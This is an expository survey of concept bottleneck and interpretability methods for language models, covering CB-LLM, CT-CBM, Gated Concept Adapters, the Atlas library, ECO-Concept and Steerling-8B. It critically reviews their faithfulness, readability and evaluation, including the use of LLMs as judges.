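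CB-LLM's developers take the higher accuracy as a sign that the correction repairs inaccurate concept scores. But adding class information to the targets would help the classification head even if the scores described the texts no better than before. A direct test would compare the scores with human labels for the concepts before and after the correction.

Some of the paper's examples suggest that the concept names fit loosely. For a randomly chosen review that praised a restaurant's sushi and helpful staff, the top five concepts included "engaging podcasts", "quick and easy setup" and "clear signage for directions". These are typical of positive Yelp reviews of other businesses, not of this restaurant. A complaint about the price of a haircut produced "excessive fees", which fits, but also "no valet service". A layer that had learned the class well but the individual concepts poorly would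 produce explanations like these, though poor similarity scores could also produce them.

CB-LLM took its similarity function from the label-free concept bottleneck model, an image classifier that also works without human concept labels. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found that this classifier remained almost as accurate after shuffling the concept labels. This is another reason for caution about CB-LLM, because the image classifier's accuracy hardly depended on whether the concept names were right.

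### What the crowd ratings measure

CB-LLM's developers also paid crowd workers to judge what they call faithfulness. In the first task, workers rated from 1 to 5 how well a concept's name matched the five texts that activated it most. CB-LLM averaged 4.12 and a comparison model averaged 2.75. The difference came from three of the datasets, and on film reviews both models scored 3.47. In the second task, workers compared the top five concepts that each model gave for a text. Half of the answers favoured CB-LLM's explanation and about 29% favoured the comparison model's.

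Neither task tests causal faithfulness. With a linear head, each concept's contribution to the score is correct by construction, so workers have nothing to check. In the second task, workers judge whether the concept names look relevant to the text and the prediction, which measures plausibility. A layer that first computed the class internally and then activated plausible concepts would do well on this task.

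The first task comes closer to testing semantic faithfulness, because a name that fits the texts is some evidence of what the variable encodes. But workers saw only the texts with the strongest activations, which are the easiest cases, and only for the five most active concepts in each dataset. Three workers rated each one. Even these texts can fit the name poorly. One of the top five for "clever and unexpected humor" is a complaint about a film that relies on crude slapstick. The variable seems to respond to humour in general, whether or not the reviewer found it clever.

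The comparison model was also weak. The paper presents it as a combination of the Text Bottleneck Model and C3M, but the developers rebuilt it themselves. They had Llama 3 label 1,000 texts per dataset, whereas the original methods used GPT-4 or ChatGPT, and C3M also used human labels. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of how either published method would have done. The paper's appendix instead describes the comparison as a "random baseline", with randomly selected texts and explanations, which would have been much easier to beat.

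### How many concepts are enough?

With several hundred concepts in the layer, even a sparse head can be hard to read. In *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) criticise both C3M and CB-LLM for using more concepts than the task needs. Their method, CT-CBM, starts with an already trained classifier and looks for the smallest set of concepts that can replace the classifier's activation. They call such a set complete.

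CT-CBM takes its candidate concepts from the texts. Gemma-2-9B, a small open language model, lists the main topics of each text, which takes one query per text regardless of the number of concepts. A clustering program groups topics with similar meanings, and Gemma names each group based on its 15 most central members. For example, "demoniac monster" and "diabolic creature" are both grouped under "supernatural entities".

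The method then ranks the candidates with the help of a concept activation vector, which it computes more simply than Kim and colleagues did:

v = (average z of texts with the concept) − (average z of texts without it)

Each candidate concept's rank depends on the product of two numbers, its importance and how easily it can be detected. To measure importance, CT-CBM uses integrated gradients, which divides the classifier's score for the true label among the numbers in the activation z and gives a list q(x) for each text x. The concept's importance is the average size of v · q(x), where v is the concept's direction, so it is high when v gives large weight to the parts of the activation that matter for the label. To measure how easily the concept can be detected, CT-CBM marks it as present whenever v · z is above its median and compares the result with the concept labels. It scores the match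 by F1, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms.

The first set of concepts has to cover at least 99% of the training texts. To avoid near-duplicates, CT-CBM picks from different groups of concepts that tend to occur together. It then adds concepts in rounds, and in each round it compares two versions of the model:

- without a side channel: score = f(c)
- with a side channel: score = f(c) + r(z)

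Here the side channel r is a linear function of the whole activation, so it can use anything the concepts miss. The search stops when the model without r reaches at least 95% of the performance of the model with it, and CT-CBM then discards r. In an earlier version of the paper, *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Unsupervised Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), the search instead stopped when r's share of the score no longer fell.

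The table gives the results with BERT. The researchers reran CB-LLM themselves, and both methods drew on the same lists of concepts.

| Dataset | Accuracy of ordinary BERT | Accuracy of CT-CBM | Accuracy of CB-LLM | Concepts in CT-CBM | Concepts in CB-LLM | Concept F1 of CT-CBM | Concept F1 of CB-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 91.0% | 90.6% | 90.0% | 12 | 41 | 74.5 | 56.0 |
| DBpedia | 99.4% | 99.5% | 99.3% | 18 | 63 | 92.9 | 56.0 |
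| Contract clauses | 95.6% | 96.1% | 95.1% | 13 | 78 | 80.2 | 47.7 |
| Medical abstracts | 62.7% | 56.7% | 57.9% | 15 | 57 | 62.3 | 29.2 |
| Film genres | 91.7% | 92.7% | 91.4% | 14 | 68 | 84.5 | 29.8 |

CT-CBM matches the accuracy of CB-LLM with less than a third of the concepts, so a reader has far fewer to check. The concept F1 scores are harder to compare. CT-CBM tends to select concepts that are easy to detect, so its average covers a dozen easy concepts, while CB-LLM's covers the full list. CB-LLM also produces graded values, which the researchers converted to yes or no for scoring. Gemma supplied the correct answers for the F1 scores, so a high score means agreement with another language model.

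The ranking matters less on some tasks than others. On AG News, replacing the importance scores with random numbers gave an average accuracy of 90.5% and a concept F1 of 73.9, practically the same as the full method. On film genres, the same replacement lowered the concept F1 from 84.5 to 71.9. Apparently, many different sets of a dozen concepts can separate four broad news topics, so the dozen that CT-CBM reports for AG News don't show which topics the original BERT relied on.

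Labelling concepts with fewer queries makes CT-CBM worse at detecting them. For the results in the table, Gemma answered a separate question about each concept in each text, as C3M requires. With labels from CT-CBM's own topic lists, which take fewer queries, the concept F1 on AG News fell from 74.5 to 52.1, slightly below C3M's 54.8 on the same labels. On DBpedia it fell only to 81.1. The method does not need a large LLM, and on DBpedia even a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters gave good results.

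CT-CBM also uses "complete" in a narrow sense, because it compares the concept model only with its own side-channel version, which may be worse than the original classifier. On medical abstracts, the final model was six percentage points less accurate than ordinary BERT. The search can also stop before the named concepts cover the task, because the side channel adds little if the concept values already carry hidden information about the label. A high concept F1 doesn't rule this out. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes that, in image models, even accurate concept values can leak such information.

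Even a concept from a complete set may explain little. In one of the researchers' examples, replacing the word "stock" with "man" in a business story made the model label it as sport. The concept values shifted from "financial terms related to money" to "acronyms and initials". This identifies the variable behind the mistake, but a reader still has to guess why acronyms should count as evidence of sport.

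### Concepts at several layers

C3M, CB-LLM and CT-CBM all place the concept layer at the end of the language model. *Concept Layers* (2025) lists this placement among the limits of CB-LLM, along with its need for an outside LLM and its restriction to one task at a time. A bottleneck at the end can't show whether the evidence for a label appeared early in the network, where activations stay close to the wording, or only after many layers.

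Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, attach a small module to each of RoBERTa's 12 layers. For every token, the module compresses the activation and turns it into a list u of 56 numbers. A gate then decides how much of each number gets through:

c = sigmoid((Wu + b) / τ) ⊙ u

The constant τ controls how sharply the gate opens or closes. A weighted average over the tokens leaves 56 values per layer, or 672 in all. The score for label k is

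scoreₖ = bₖ + Σ aₖₗ (wₖ · cₗ)

where the sum runs over the layers l, cₗ holds the 56 values from layer l, wₖ holds the weights for the label, and aₖₗ says how much the label draws on that layer. A value's contribution is its share of this sum.

These contributions add up exactly for a given text, but they don't exactly predict the effect of an edit, which they would with a plain linear head. The layer weights aₖₗ depend on the concept values, so changing one value can also change the weights of the other layers. The head takes only the 672 values as input. The modules don't change RoBERTa's own activations, so everything before those values works as in an ordinary network.

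CB-LLM starts with concept names and trains a variable for each. Gated Concept Adapters train the variables first, without concept labels, and name them afterwards. Extra penalties during training discourage the model from using many variables per text and from having several variables respond to the same thing. Two language models then propose a name for each variable from the phrases and examples that activate it most, and a third chooses between the proposals. An automated audit of 300 names accepted 65% under its stricter standard. One rejected name was "politics", given to a variable whose main evidence was about sports results and injuries.

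The loss in accuracy depends on the task. On AG News, the model reached 94.4%, compared with 94.8% for ordinary RoBERTa. On a dataset with 28 emotion labels, macro-F1 fell from 0.523 to 0.459, with the largest drops for rare emotions. The researchers recovered most of this loss by fine-tuning RoBERTa on the emotions, then freezing it before training the modules, which raised macro-F1 to 0.509. They used a newer model, ModernBERT, to detect toxic comments, and F1 on the main label fell only from 0.716 to 0.708.

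Spreading the concepts over 12 layers did not improve the predictions. On emotions, a version with a single bottleneck at the last layer also scored 0.459. Using 12 layers does show where the evidence arises, which depends on how the model was trained. When the whole model was trained together, predictions of different emotions drew on early, middle and late layers. With the frozen RoBERTa, predictions of nearly all emotions drew mainly on late layers, presumably because fine-tuning had already concentrated the relevant information there.

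To check that the head uses the concept values, Ranjbar and colleagues set the ten values that most supported an emotion label to zero. The label's probability fell by 0.283 on average, compared with 0.001 when they set ten random values to zero. In a joking message that also expressed affection for someone's surname, the probability of amusement fell from 0.87 to 0.11. Random removal is a weak comparison, however, because most of the 672 values are close to zero for any one text.

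The test also doesn't measure whether the values make sense to people. On the emotion data, a version without the special penalties, whose values overlapped more, showed a larger drop (0.371) than the full method. On AG News the full method showed the larger effect, with a gap between targeted and random removal of 0.395, compared with 0.049 without the penalties. The researchers treat the size of the drop as a sign that the head relies on the values, not that the values are interpretable.

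They also reran CB-LLM once on AG News. It had a similar accuracy, 94.5%, and a gap of 0.309, but it scored 0.82 on a measure of how closely each concept goes with a single label, while their own models scored between 0.39 and 0.51. This difference would be expected from CB-LLM's correction step, which allows each concept to be active only in texts of its own class.

A concept layer doesn't make a classifier fair by itself, as the toxicity model shows. A model can wrongly score a comment as toxic for mentioning a religion or ethnic group, because such words are common in abusive comments. To reduce this effect, Ranjbar and colleagues froze the finished model and trained a small set of multipliers for its concept values. Swapping one identity term for another then changed the toxicity score by an average of 0.236, down from 0.448. However, F1 on the main label fell from 0.708 to 0.698, and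 one measure of calibration got worse.

In their last experiment, they replaced the short list of labels with the full vocabulary of Qwen2-7B, a text-generating model, and had the model predict a missing verb. Its top prediction was correct 50.8% of the time with the concept modules and 52.7% without them. The correct verb was among its top ten predictions 80.9% of the time with the modules and 86.8% without. On average, 546 of the 768 concept values were active for each sentence, too many for a person to read as an explanation.

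## What concepts do LLMs produce, and do people recognise them?

All of these methods need concept names, and an LLM usually writes them. Published concept sets contain several kinds:

| Form | Examples | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | "terrorism and security threats" | *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* |
| Opinion on an aspect | "lack of humor or wit", "unattractive store layout" | *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* |
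| Adjective | "insulting", "conciliatory" | Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues |
| Yes/no question | "Does the patient currently have diabetes?" | Feng and colleagues |
| Tone or purpose | "lighthearted", "how-to" | Madsen and colleagues |

A question is the most exact of these forms because it defines what the concept's value should be. Feng and colleagues contrast the question about diabetes with the phrase "diabetes" alone. A note saying that a patient's mother had diabetes contains the phrase, but the answer to the question is no. They also point out that an idea such as "smoking status" has many variants, from whether the patient has quit to the broader "substance use". Two lists of concepts for the same task can therefore differ widely without either being wrong.

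### Duplicates, loose names and disguised labels

LLMs often propose the same concept more than once in different words. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), the researchers had an LLM list concepts for each of 100 image classes, and repeated this five times. It produced an average of 26.4 different concepts per class, of which 17.5 remained after the researchers removed near-synonyms, names of more than 30 characters and other unsuitable entries.

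Duplicate concepts that remain can mislead a reader. In one example from *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, a reviewer calls a taco shop cool and clean but the food bland. The concepts with the highest values include "clean and inviting ambiance" and "quiet and relaxing atmosphere". The explanation seems to list two points in the shop's favour, but the reviewer made only one and didn't mention quiet.

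Other names fit only loosely. The same model has a news concept called "human rights violations and advocacy". The five news items that activate it most include a murder retrial, a politician's attempt to clear his name and the arrest of a man accused of breaking parole. All five are about people in trouble with the law, so "criminal proceedings" would fit about as well.

A third fault is a concept that restates the label, like the "overall restaurant quality" that Ludan and colleagues found. Another example is "sports events and achievements", a concept for classifying news under four labels, one of which is sport. Some quality measures reward this fault. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, measures purity, the similarity between the average embedding of a class's concepts and the embedding of the class name. A list that contained only the class name would get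 a perfect score.

### How Atlas arrived at 33,732 concepts

Most concept sets are built for one classification task. Madsen and colleagues wanted concepts for every kind of text to train Steerling-8B, so they built a library called Atlas. The main LLM they used was Mistral Small 3.1, an open model with 24 billion parameters. They chose it largely because it kept to the required output format, since even a 1% failure rate would have spoiled nearly half a million answers.

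1. They split 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic texts, mathematics and code, into 44 million chunks. A chunk is a run of whole sentences, about 150 tokens long for most text and 256 for mathematics and code.
2. Mistral wrote 10 to 15 short tags for each chunk, covering matters such as its topic, purpose and tone. This produced about 500 million tags, of which 14 million were different.
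3. An embedding model turned each different tag into a list of 768 numbers, and a clustering program sorted the tags into 80,000 groups.
4. Mistral rated how well the tags in each group belonged together, using samples from the centre of the group, from its edge and at random. About 17,000 groups failed.
5. For each remaining group, Mistral read 50 to 100 of the tags and wrote a name of up to six words and a one-sentence description.
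6. A program linked concepts with very similar names and descriptions, and an LLM wrote one new name and description for each linked set. The first pass cut about 62,000 concepts to 39,000. Further passes, with a looser standard of similarity, left about 33,600.

Short lists of tones, demographic groups and safety-related categories brought the total to 33,732.

Tagging chunks instead of whole documents avoids mixing the tags for different subjects. One web page about Pokémon, a series of games and cartoons, yielded two chunks. The first explains how to improve the odds of finding a rare creature, and its tags include "how-to" and "technical". The second retells a cartoon episode and has the tags "storytelling" and "lighthearted".

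The number of groups was a compromise. With few groups, unrelated tags ended up together. Adding groups made them more coherent, but the gains levelled off between 40,000 and 80,000, and larger numbers began to split single ideas. Even at 80,000, the names were so repetitive that merging later removed almost half of the named concepts.

Madsen and colleagues trained a smaller model on 2.3 million of the tagged chunks to label the rest of the training text, about 11 billion chunks. They had Mistral rate from 1 to 5 how strongly each concept was present in a chunk. The average was 3.50 for concepts from Mistral's own tags and 2.94 for concepts the smaller model assigned. Human ratings of small samples were about 0.4 points higher than Mistral's. The researchers counted any score of 2 or more as a success, and 98% of the concepts from Mistral's tags met that threshold. But the instructions to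 Mistral defined 2 as "weakly present" or only tangentially related, so many of the successes could be loose labels.

### Two tests with people

An LLM can give a fluent name to a group of tags that have nothing in common, and another LLM may then approve the name. Madsen and colleagues tested for this by asking people to name concepts themselves. They drew 100 concepts from different fields and made a list of typical words for each. They ranked a word w for a concept c by its lift:

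lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

A word's lift is how common it is in chunks with the concept, divided by how common it is in all chunks. If "lure" makes up one word in 1,000 in chunks about fishing but one in 100,000 overall, its lift is 100.

In the first phase, nine annotators saw only the word lists. They named each list and rated from 1 to 5 whether the words formed a recognisable concept. Of the 303 responses, 55% gave a rating of 4 or 5, 27% gave a 3, and 17% gave a 1 or 2, meaning the words were incoherent or noisy. The annotators agreed unanimously on whether the words were coherent for only 53% of the concepts.

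In the second phase, eight annotators rated how well several names fitted the same word list, across 34 concepts. Each list came with the Atlas name, two human names and two near misses (names of different but related Atlas concepts). Annotators didn't know where a name came from and never rated one they had written.

| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas, written by an LLM | 3.98 |
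| Annotators in the first phase | 3.50 |
| Concept whose name has a similar embedding | 2.72 |
| Neighbouring concept in a library subject classification | 2.08 |

The second phase is good evidence that the LLM was naming real patterns, at least for these 34 concepts. Its advantage over the human names was also larger for clear word lists than for noisy ones. A model that only wrote plausible names should have done about equally well on both. The study doesn't show that LLMs are better than people at naming concepts, because the annotators had only the word lists, while Mistral had seen 50 to 100 tags, and some concepts required specialist knowledge that the annotators may not have had.

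The closer near misses, which were names belonging to other concepts, scored 2.72, within 0.8 points of the names that people had written for the right concept. So someone who sees only a wrong name and a list of typical words may well accept it.

The word lists came from texts to which Atlas had assigned the concept, and the annotators judged whether a name fitted those words. Neither phase involved a model's variables, so the study didn't test semantic faithfulness and could not have revealed a variable named "sports" that also encodes gender.

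### Measuring readability without people

Few projects can pay people to check thousands of concepts, so Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) looked for a cheaper substitute in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*. They defined readability as how well people can understand a concept, and assumed that a concept is readable if the words that activate it most have similar meanings. They studied 200 variables, half neurons and half from sparse autoencoders, in Pythia-70M, a very small language model.

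Their best measure starts with the words that most activate a variable, together with the context words that contribute most to that activation. It then computes the similarity of each pair of words from their embeddings e:

similarity(i, j) = e(i) · e(j) / (|e(i)| |e(j)|)

The readability score is the average over all pairs. One variable that responded to "north", "west" and "South" scored among the best, and one that responded to "task", "carbohydrates" and "musician" scored among the worst. The researchers also computed an output version of the score, using the words that become most likely when the variable is strongly active.

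Three people rated the same variables, and their ratings agreed fairly well. The rank correlation between the automatic scores and the human ratings was 0.70 for input words and 0.80 for output words, where 1 means identical rankings. The main alternative at the time was to have GPT-4 describe a variable and then predict its activations in other texts from the description alone. Scores based on the accuracy of those predictions had a correlation with the human ratings of 0.67 for input words but only 0.12 for output words. Li and colleagues rejected this method because the scores changed too much when they repeated the calculation. It also cost about a dollar per concept.

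Scoring by word similarity favours concepts with a distinctive vocabulary. Texts about compass directions share many words, but sarcastic texts may share almost none, so a variable that detected sarcasm perfectly could score badly. The Atlas word lists have the same limitation, which may be one reason annotators found some of them noisy.

Li and colleagues measured faithfulness separately, by how much the output changes when the concept is removed from an activation. If h is the activation and v is the concept's direction, the activation without the concept is

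h′ = h − ((v · h) / (v · v)) v

The score is the average difference between the model's output from h and its output from h′. The researchers compared several versions of this score. Some measured the difference in, for example, the score of the predicted word or the whole set of probabilities. Others instead added a tiny amount of the concept.

The correlation between the faithfulness and readability measures was at most 0.3. Readability scores therefore can't show which concepts a model relies on, because they may rank a variable with an obvious meaning but almost no effect on the output above an influential one that is hard to describe.

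### Training a model to be easier to describe

All of these checks happen after the concepts have been produced. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ECO-Concept, a text classifier that uses an LLM's assessment of its concepts to change them during training.

The classifier starts with 20 unnamed concepts and no concept labels. For every word in a text, it computes each concept's attention to the word, a number between 0 and 1. The concepts compete for words, so each word mostly belongs to only a few of them. A concept's value is the sum of its attention over the whole text, and a linear head predicts the text's label from the 20 values. Extra penalties encourage each concept to respond to similar things in different texts, and different concepts to respond to different things.

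After this first round of training, GPT-4o sees the ten texts that activate a concept most, with the attention on each word. It either summarises the concept in ten words or fewer or answers that it found no relation. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then gets the summary without the attention numbers and marks the related words in 100 texts with 1 and all others with 0. If the summary describes the concept well, these marks should resemble the attention. The training penalty is

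L = average over concepts of βₘ × ‖Aₘ − Sₘ‖²

where Aₘ is the attention that concept m pays to the words of a text and Sₘ is the list of marks. The weight βₘ is larger for concepts with more influence on the prediction. If GPT-4o found no relation, all the marks are 0, so training pushes the concept's attention towards zero.

Suppose GPT-4o summarises a concept in beer reviews as "appearance". GPT-4o-mini marks "golden" with 1 and "refreshing" with 0, while the concept's attention is 0.8 on "golden" and 0.5 on "refreshing". The squared differences are 0.04 and 0.25, so training mainly reduces the attention on "refreshing". This changes the classifier so that the concept fits its summary better, whereas an ordinary explainer can only change the summary. The process repeats until the summaries stop changing, which took at most three rounds.

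ECO-Concept was as accurate as an ordinary RoBERTa classifier on all seven datasets. The LLM found a clear meaning in 60% to 85% of ECO-Concept's concepts, depending on the dataset. The prediction head still uses the remaining concepts, so a prediction may depend partly on concepts with no clear meaning.

Sun and colleagues also ran an intruder test, in which people saw four highlighted texts and picked the one that didn't belong to the same concept. They were right 70% to 90% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With Cockatiel, an earlier method that extracts concepts from a finished classifier, they were right 63% to 85% of the time. In a separate survey, people rated their agreement with GPT-4o's summaries at 4.1 to 4.6 out of 5 on average. The survey is a weaker test than the first phase of the Atlas study, because people may accept a summary they would never have written themselves.

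These tests compared ECO-Concept with other methods, so they don't isolate the effect of the LLM's feedback. To isolate it, the researchers trained a version without the feedback and compared the two on three automatic measures. Two of these use an LLM to judge the concepts, and the feedback trained the model to satisfy a similar judgement. The third, which measures whether a concept's top words form a coherent topic, also improved on most datasets. This is encouraging but indirect evidence that the feedback makes concepts clearer to people.

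### When LLMs grade LLMs

Atlas relies on a single LLM, Mistral, at almost every stage. Mistral wrote the tags, rated and named the groups, and judged whether the concepts were present in the text and whether the variables in Steerling-8B matched their names. The instructions for that last task describe the name as "human-assigned", although Mistral had written it. If Mistral misunderstands a technical term, it may make the same mistake when tagging, naming and judging, and the scores will still look good.

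Using several LLM judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) had Claude Haiku, Gemini Flash and DeepSeek rank the concepts from three methods on 600 test cases. The judges saw each text's true label and the classifier's prediction, and ranked the concepts by how well they fitted the output, so a concept that merely restated the label would do well. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) also showed its judges the predicted label. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.53 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings.

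Comparisons of LLM and human judgements give mixed results. In *RouterInterp* (2026), an LLM that gave yes/no labels to score explanations agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, although only two people labelled each example. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) measured agreement between an LLM and people using kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.86 for whether an explanation identified the task correctly and 0.75 for the quality of the description, but only 0.48 for whether a plan to test the explanation was sound. People also agreed less with each other about the plans.

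Agreement is weaker still when the task is to interpret a text. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) compared human and LLM ratings of interpretations written by five models. The highest correlation with human accuracy ratings was 0.63, which was not statistically significant with only five models. LLM judges can also see connections that might not exist. *LatentLens* (2026), which introduced a method for describing how language models represent parts of an image, found that its judge did this more often when given whole sentences instead of single words.

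The intruder test avoids part of the circularity, because it needs no concept name and the right answer is known in advance. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) gave such a test to people and five LLMs, using 56 variables from sparse autoencoders. The correlation between an LLM's accuracy and people's accuracy ranged from 0.64 for the smallest model to 0.84 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's results correlated more strongly with those of two other LLMs (0.88 and 0.91), so even on this test, agreement between LLMs somewhat overstates their agreement with people. The test also measures only whether the texts have something recognisable in common, not whether the name an LLM later gives them is right.

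## Can a model that writes text be made to predict through concepts?

A classifier of restaurant reviews chooses between a few labels, so a dozen concepts may be enough. A model that writes text chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 100,000. Knowing that a passage complains about price doesn't tell you whether the next word is "the" or "a", how to spell a name or where the sentence should end. Nobody has a list of named concepts that covers all of these choices.

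Text generators built around concepts have a side channel, usually a set of unlabelled units next to the concept units. The output head uses both to predict the next token. Training rewards the right token regardless of which units it came from, so the concept values may be accurate but barely affect the text.

### Stripping concepts from the side channel

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* builds a version of CB-LLM for text generation on the open model Llama 3 8B. The activation feeds a concept layer and an unlabelled layer in parallel, and a linear head computes every token's score from both layers' outputs. To keep the concepts out of the unlabelled layer, the developers add an adversary, a small linear classifier that learns to predict the concept from that layer's output alone. The unlabelled layer learns to produce output from which the adversary can't distinguish the concepts.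 The developers discard the adversary after training.

The full training loss has five terms:

L = L_c + L_t + L_d + L_e + λR

- L_c is the cross-entropy between the concept layer's output and the concept label.
- L_t is the usual loss for predicting the next token.
- L_d is the adversary's own cross-entropy, which trains it to find the concept.
- L_e = Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the probability that the adversary gives to concept k. This term trains the unlabelled layer and the language model beneath it.
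- R penalises large weights between concepts and tokens, as in the classification version.

With four concepts, L_e is 0 when the adversary is certain of one concept and falls to its minimum of about −1.39 when every concept gets a probability of 0.25. Minimising L_e therefore pushes the adversary towards a blind guess.

To test whether the concepts control the text, the developers set one concept's unit to 100 and the others to 0, then had the model write 100 tokens without a prompt. They used a separate classifier to check whether the text belonged to the intended class. They also measured how often the most active concept unit matched the true class of an existing text.

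| Dataset | Concepts | Steering success with adversary | Steering success without adversary | Detection accuracy with adversary | Detection accuracy without adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 2 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 98.6% | 98.3% |
| AG News | 4 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 94.4% | 94.2% |
| DBpedia | 14 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 99.2% | 99.3% |

The DBpedia row shows that accurate concept values are not enough to steer the model. Without the adversary, the concept units recognised the type of entry 99.3% of the time, but setting them produced the intended type only 21% of the time. That is still about three times the guessing rate for 14 types of entry, and the 52% for four news topics is about twice the guessing rate. So the concept units already had some influence, and the adversary made it much stronger. The paper describes steering without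 the adversary as close to random, which is fair only for film reviews, where guessing would give 50%.

The text became somewhat less fluent. The developers measured its perplexity, which is high when another language model, in this case the original Llama 3, assigns the text a low probability. The concept model's perplexity was 13.0 on Yelp, compared with 6.6 for an ordinary fine-tuned Llama 3, and 18.3 on AG News, compared with 12.5. On DBpedia the concept model did slightly better. The developers consider such differences harmless because the perplexity of incoherent text can reach about 500. But on film reviews, the adversary itself roughly doubled perplexity, from 59 to 116.

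The main limitation is that the concepts were only the classes of each dataset, such as "positive" and "negative" for one model and four news topics for another. According to the paper, automatic scoring could supply a longer list, but these experiments didn't use one. If a model with four topics writes "The striker scored twice", the concept layer can account for the sports vocabulary, but the unlabelled units have to account for nearly everything else. The adversary is also linear, so it can only remove information that a linear classifier could find.

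A few concepts can still be useful for controlling what a model writes. The developers also trained a chatbot with four concept units. Two detect whether a request is harmless or harmful, and two make the reply harmless or toxic. The chatbot classified 99.96% of test requests correctly, and setting the reply units had the intended effect 91% of the time.

### Steerling-8B's three-part activation

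Steerling-8B has far more concepts, the 33,732 in the Atlas library. Guide Labs released the model in February 2026, and *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) presents a chat product that runs on it. Most of the evidence about the model comes from the company. In *Can You See What's Inside?*, an engineer's account of running the model on a desktop machine, Morishige (2026) found no third-party benchmarks as of March 2026.

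The model is a diffusion language model, trained to fill in masked tokens. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens, starting each block with the positions where its predictions are most confident. Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly because the model is already familiar with masks as stand-ins for missing words. Masking part of a prompt therefore doesn't create the unusual input that makes tests based on removing words unreliable on ordinary models.

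Just before the head, the model divides its activation h, a list of 4,096 numbers, into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The known part k̂ is a weighted sum of the vectors for the Atlas concepts:

k̂ = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + … + kₙKₙ

Each kᵢ is a concept value between 0 and 1, and Kᵢ is a learned vector for that concept. The unknown part û has the same form, but its 101,196 concepts had no names or labels during training. The residual ε is what remains.

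Since the head is linear, the score of a token y splits in the same way:

scoreᵧ = k̂ · Wᵧ + û · Wᵧ + ε · Wᵧ

where Wᵧ holds the head's weights for that token. A single named concept contributes kᵢ(Kᵢ · Wᵧ). To explain a passage, the model adds up these contributions over its tokens. In the finished model at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts are active for each token, so the list stays at 160 entries plus the residual.

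Because ε is the remainder, the three parts always add up exactly to h, and the head receives the same activation that it would have received without any concepts. The scores would add up just as exactly if h were split into three arbitrary pieces, so an exact split doesn't show that the parts are meaningful, which depends on training.

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier, stricter design with no residual, in which the head received only k̂ + û. Madsen and colleagues tested this on a smaller model and found that it made the model much less capable. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, accuracy levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% with the residual. They kept the residual but dropped it at random for part of the training to keep the model from depending on it too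 heavily.

### What keeps the parts apart

Three losses, added to the usual loss for predicting tokens, give the parts their roles.

**Concept loss.** Atlas labels say that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk of text, but not at which token. The model therefore combines its concept values over the chunk's masked tokens into the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

P = 1 − (1 − k at token 1)(1 − k at token 2) …

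If the values at three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, P is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. The loss is the cross-entropy between P and the label, averaged over all concepts.

**Reconstruction loss.** Let k* be the known part computed from the labels instead of the model's own concept values. The unknown part learns to match what k* leaves over:

L_rec = average of ‖û − (h − k*)‖²

If û matched this target perfectly and the model's concept values agreed with the labels, the residual would be zero.

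**Independence loss.** The unknown part could also repeat what the known part already contains. To discourage this, the third loss penalises covariance between them:

L_indep = ‖ΨᵀΦ‖² / (d²(M − 1))

Φ and Ψ hold the known and unknown parts at M masked positions, with their averages subtracted, and d is the length of the activation. The loss is zero when no number in one part is linearly correlated with any number in the other. Madsen and colleagues argue that only linear independence matters because the head is linear. Linear independence doesn't rule out nonlinear overlap, so the unknown part could still contain a named concept in another form.

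This penalty is practical for 33,732 concepts because it only compares two lists of numbers, whereas CB-LLM's adversary checks the side channel for particular labelled concepts.

Leakage can also affect the known part. If the head always used the model's own concept values, the token loss could push additional information into them. To prevent this, Madsen and colleagues use teacher forcing, which replaces k̂ with k* in a random share of cases. The share starts at 100% and falls to 50% during the main training run. In a small test model, letting it fall to zero made no difference to benchmark results, but it lowered the average rating of how well the concept vectors matched their names from 3.7 to about 2.6 out of 5.

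A user's text comes without labels, so the final model has to work without them. After a main training run of 1.2 trillion tokens, Madsen and colleagues therefore reduced teacher forcing to zero over a further 150 billion tokens.

The separation weakened in the last third of the main run, when the independence loss rose sharply. Small-scale tests had not predicted this. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to reduced teacher forcing and a schedule that by then was hiding most of the input. In further training, they hid tokens at rates spread evenly over a range and added a penalty for overlap between the residual and the known part. This reduced the independence loss by 19%, but the loss rose again when they trained the model to follow instructions.

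### Four metrics and the missing split

Madsen and colleagues judge the concept module by four figures, measured after the main run, after the further training and after instruction training:

| Metric | Better if | Main run | Further training | Instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Lower | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution (0 to 1) | Higher | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
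| Known concept alignment (1 to 5) | Higher | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

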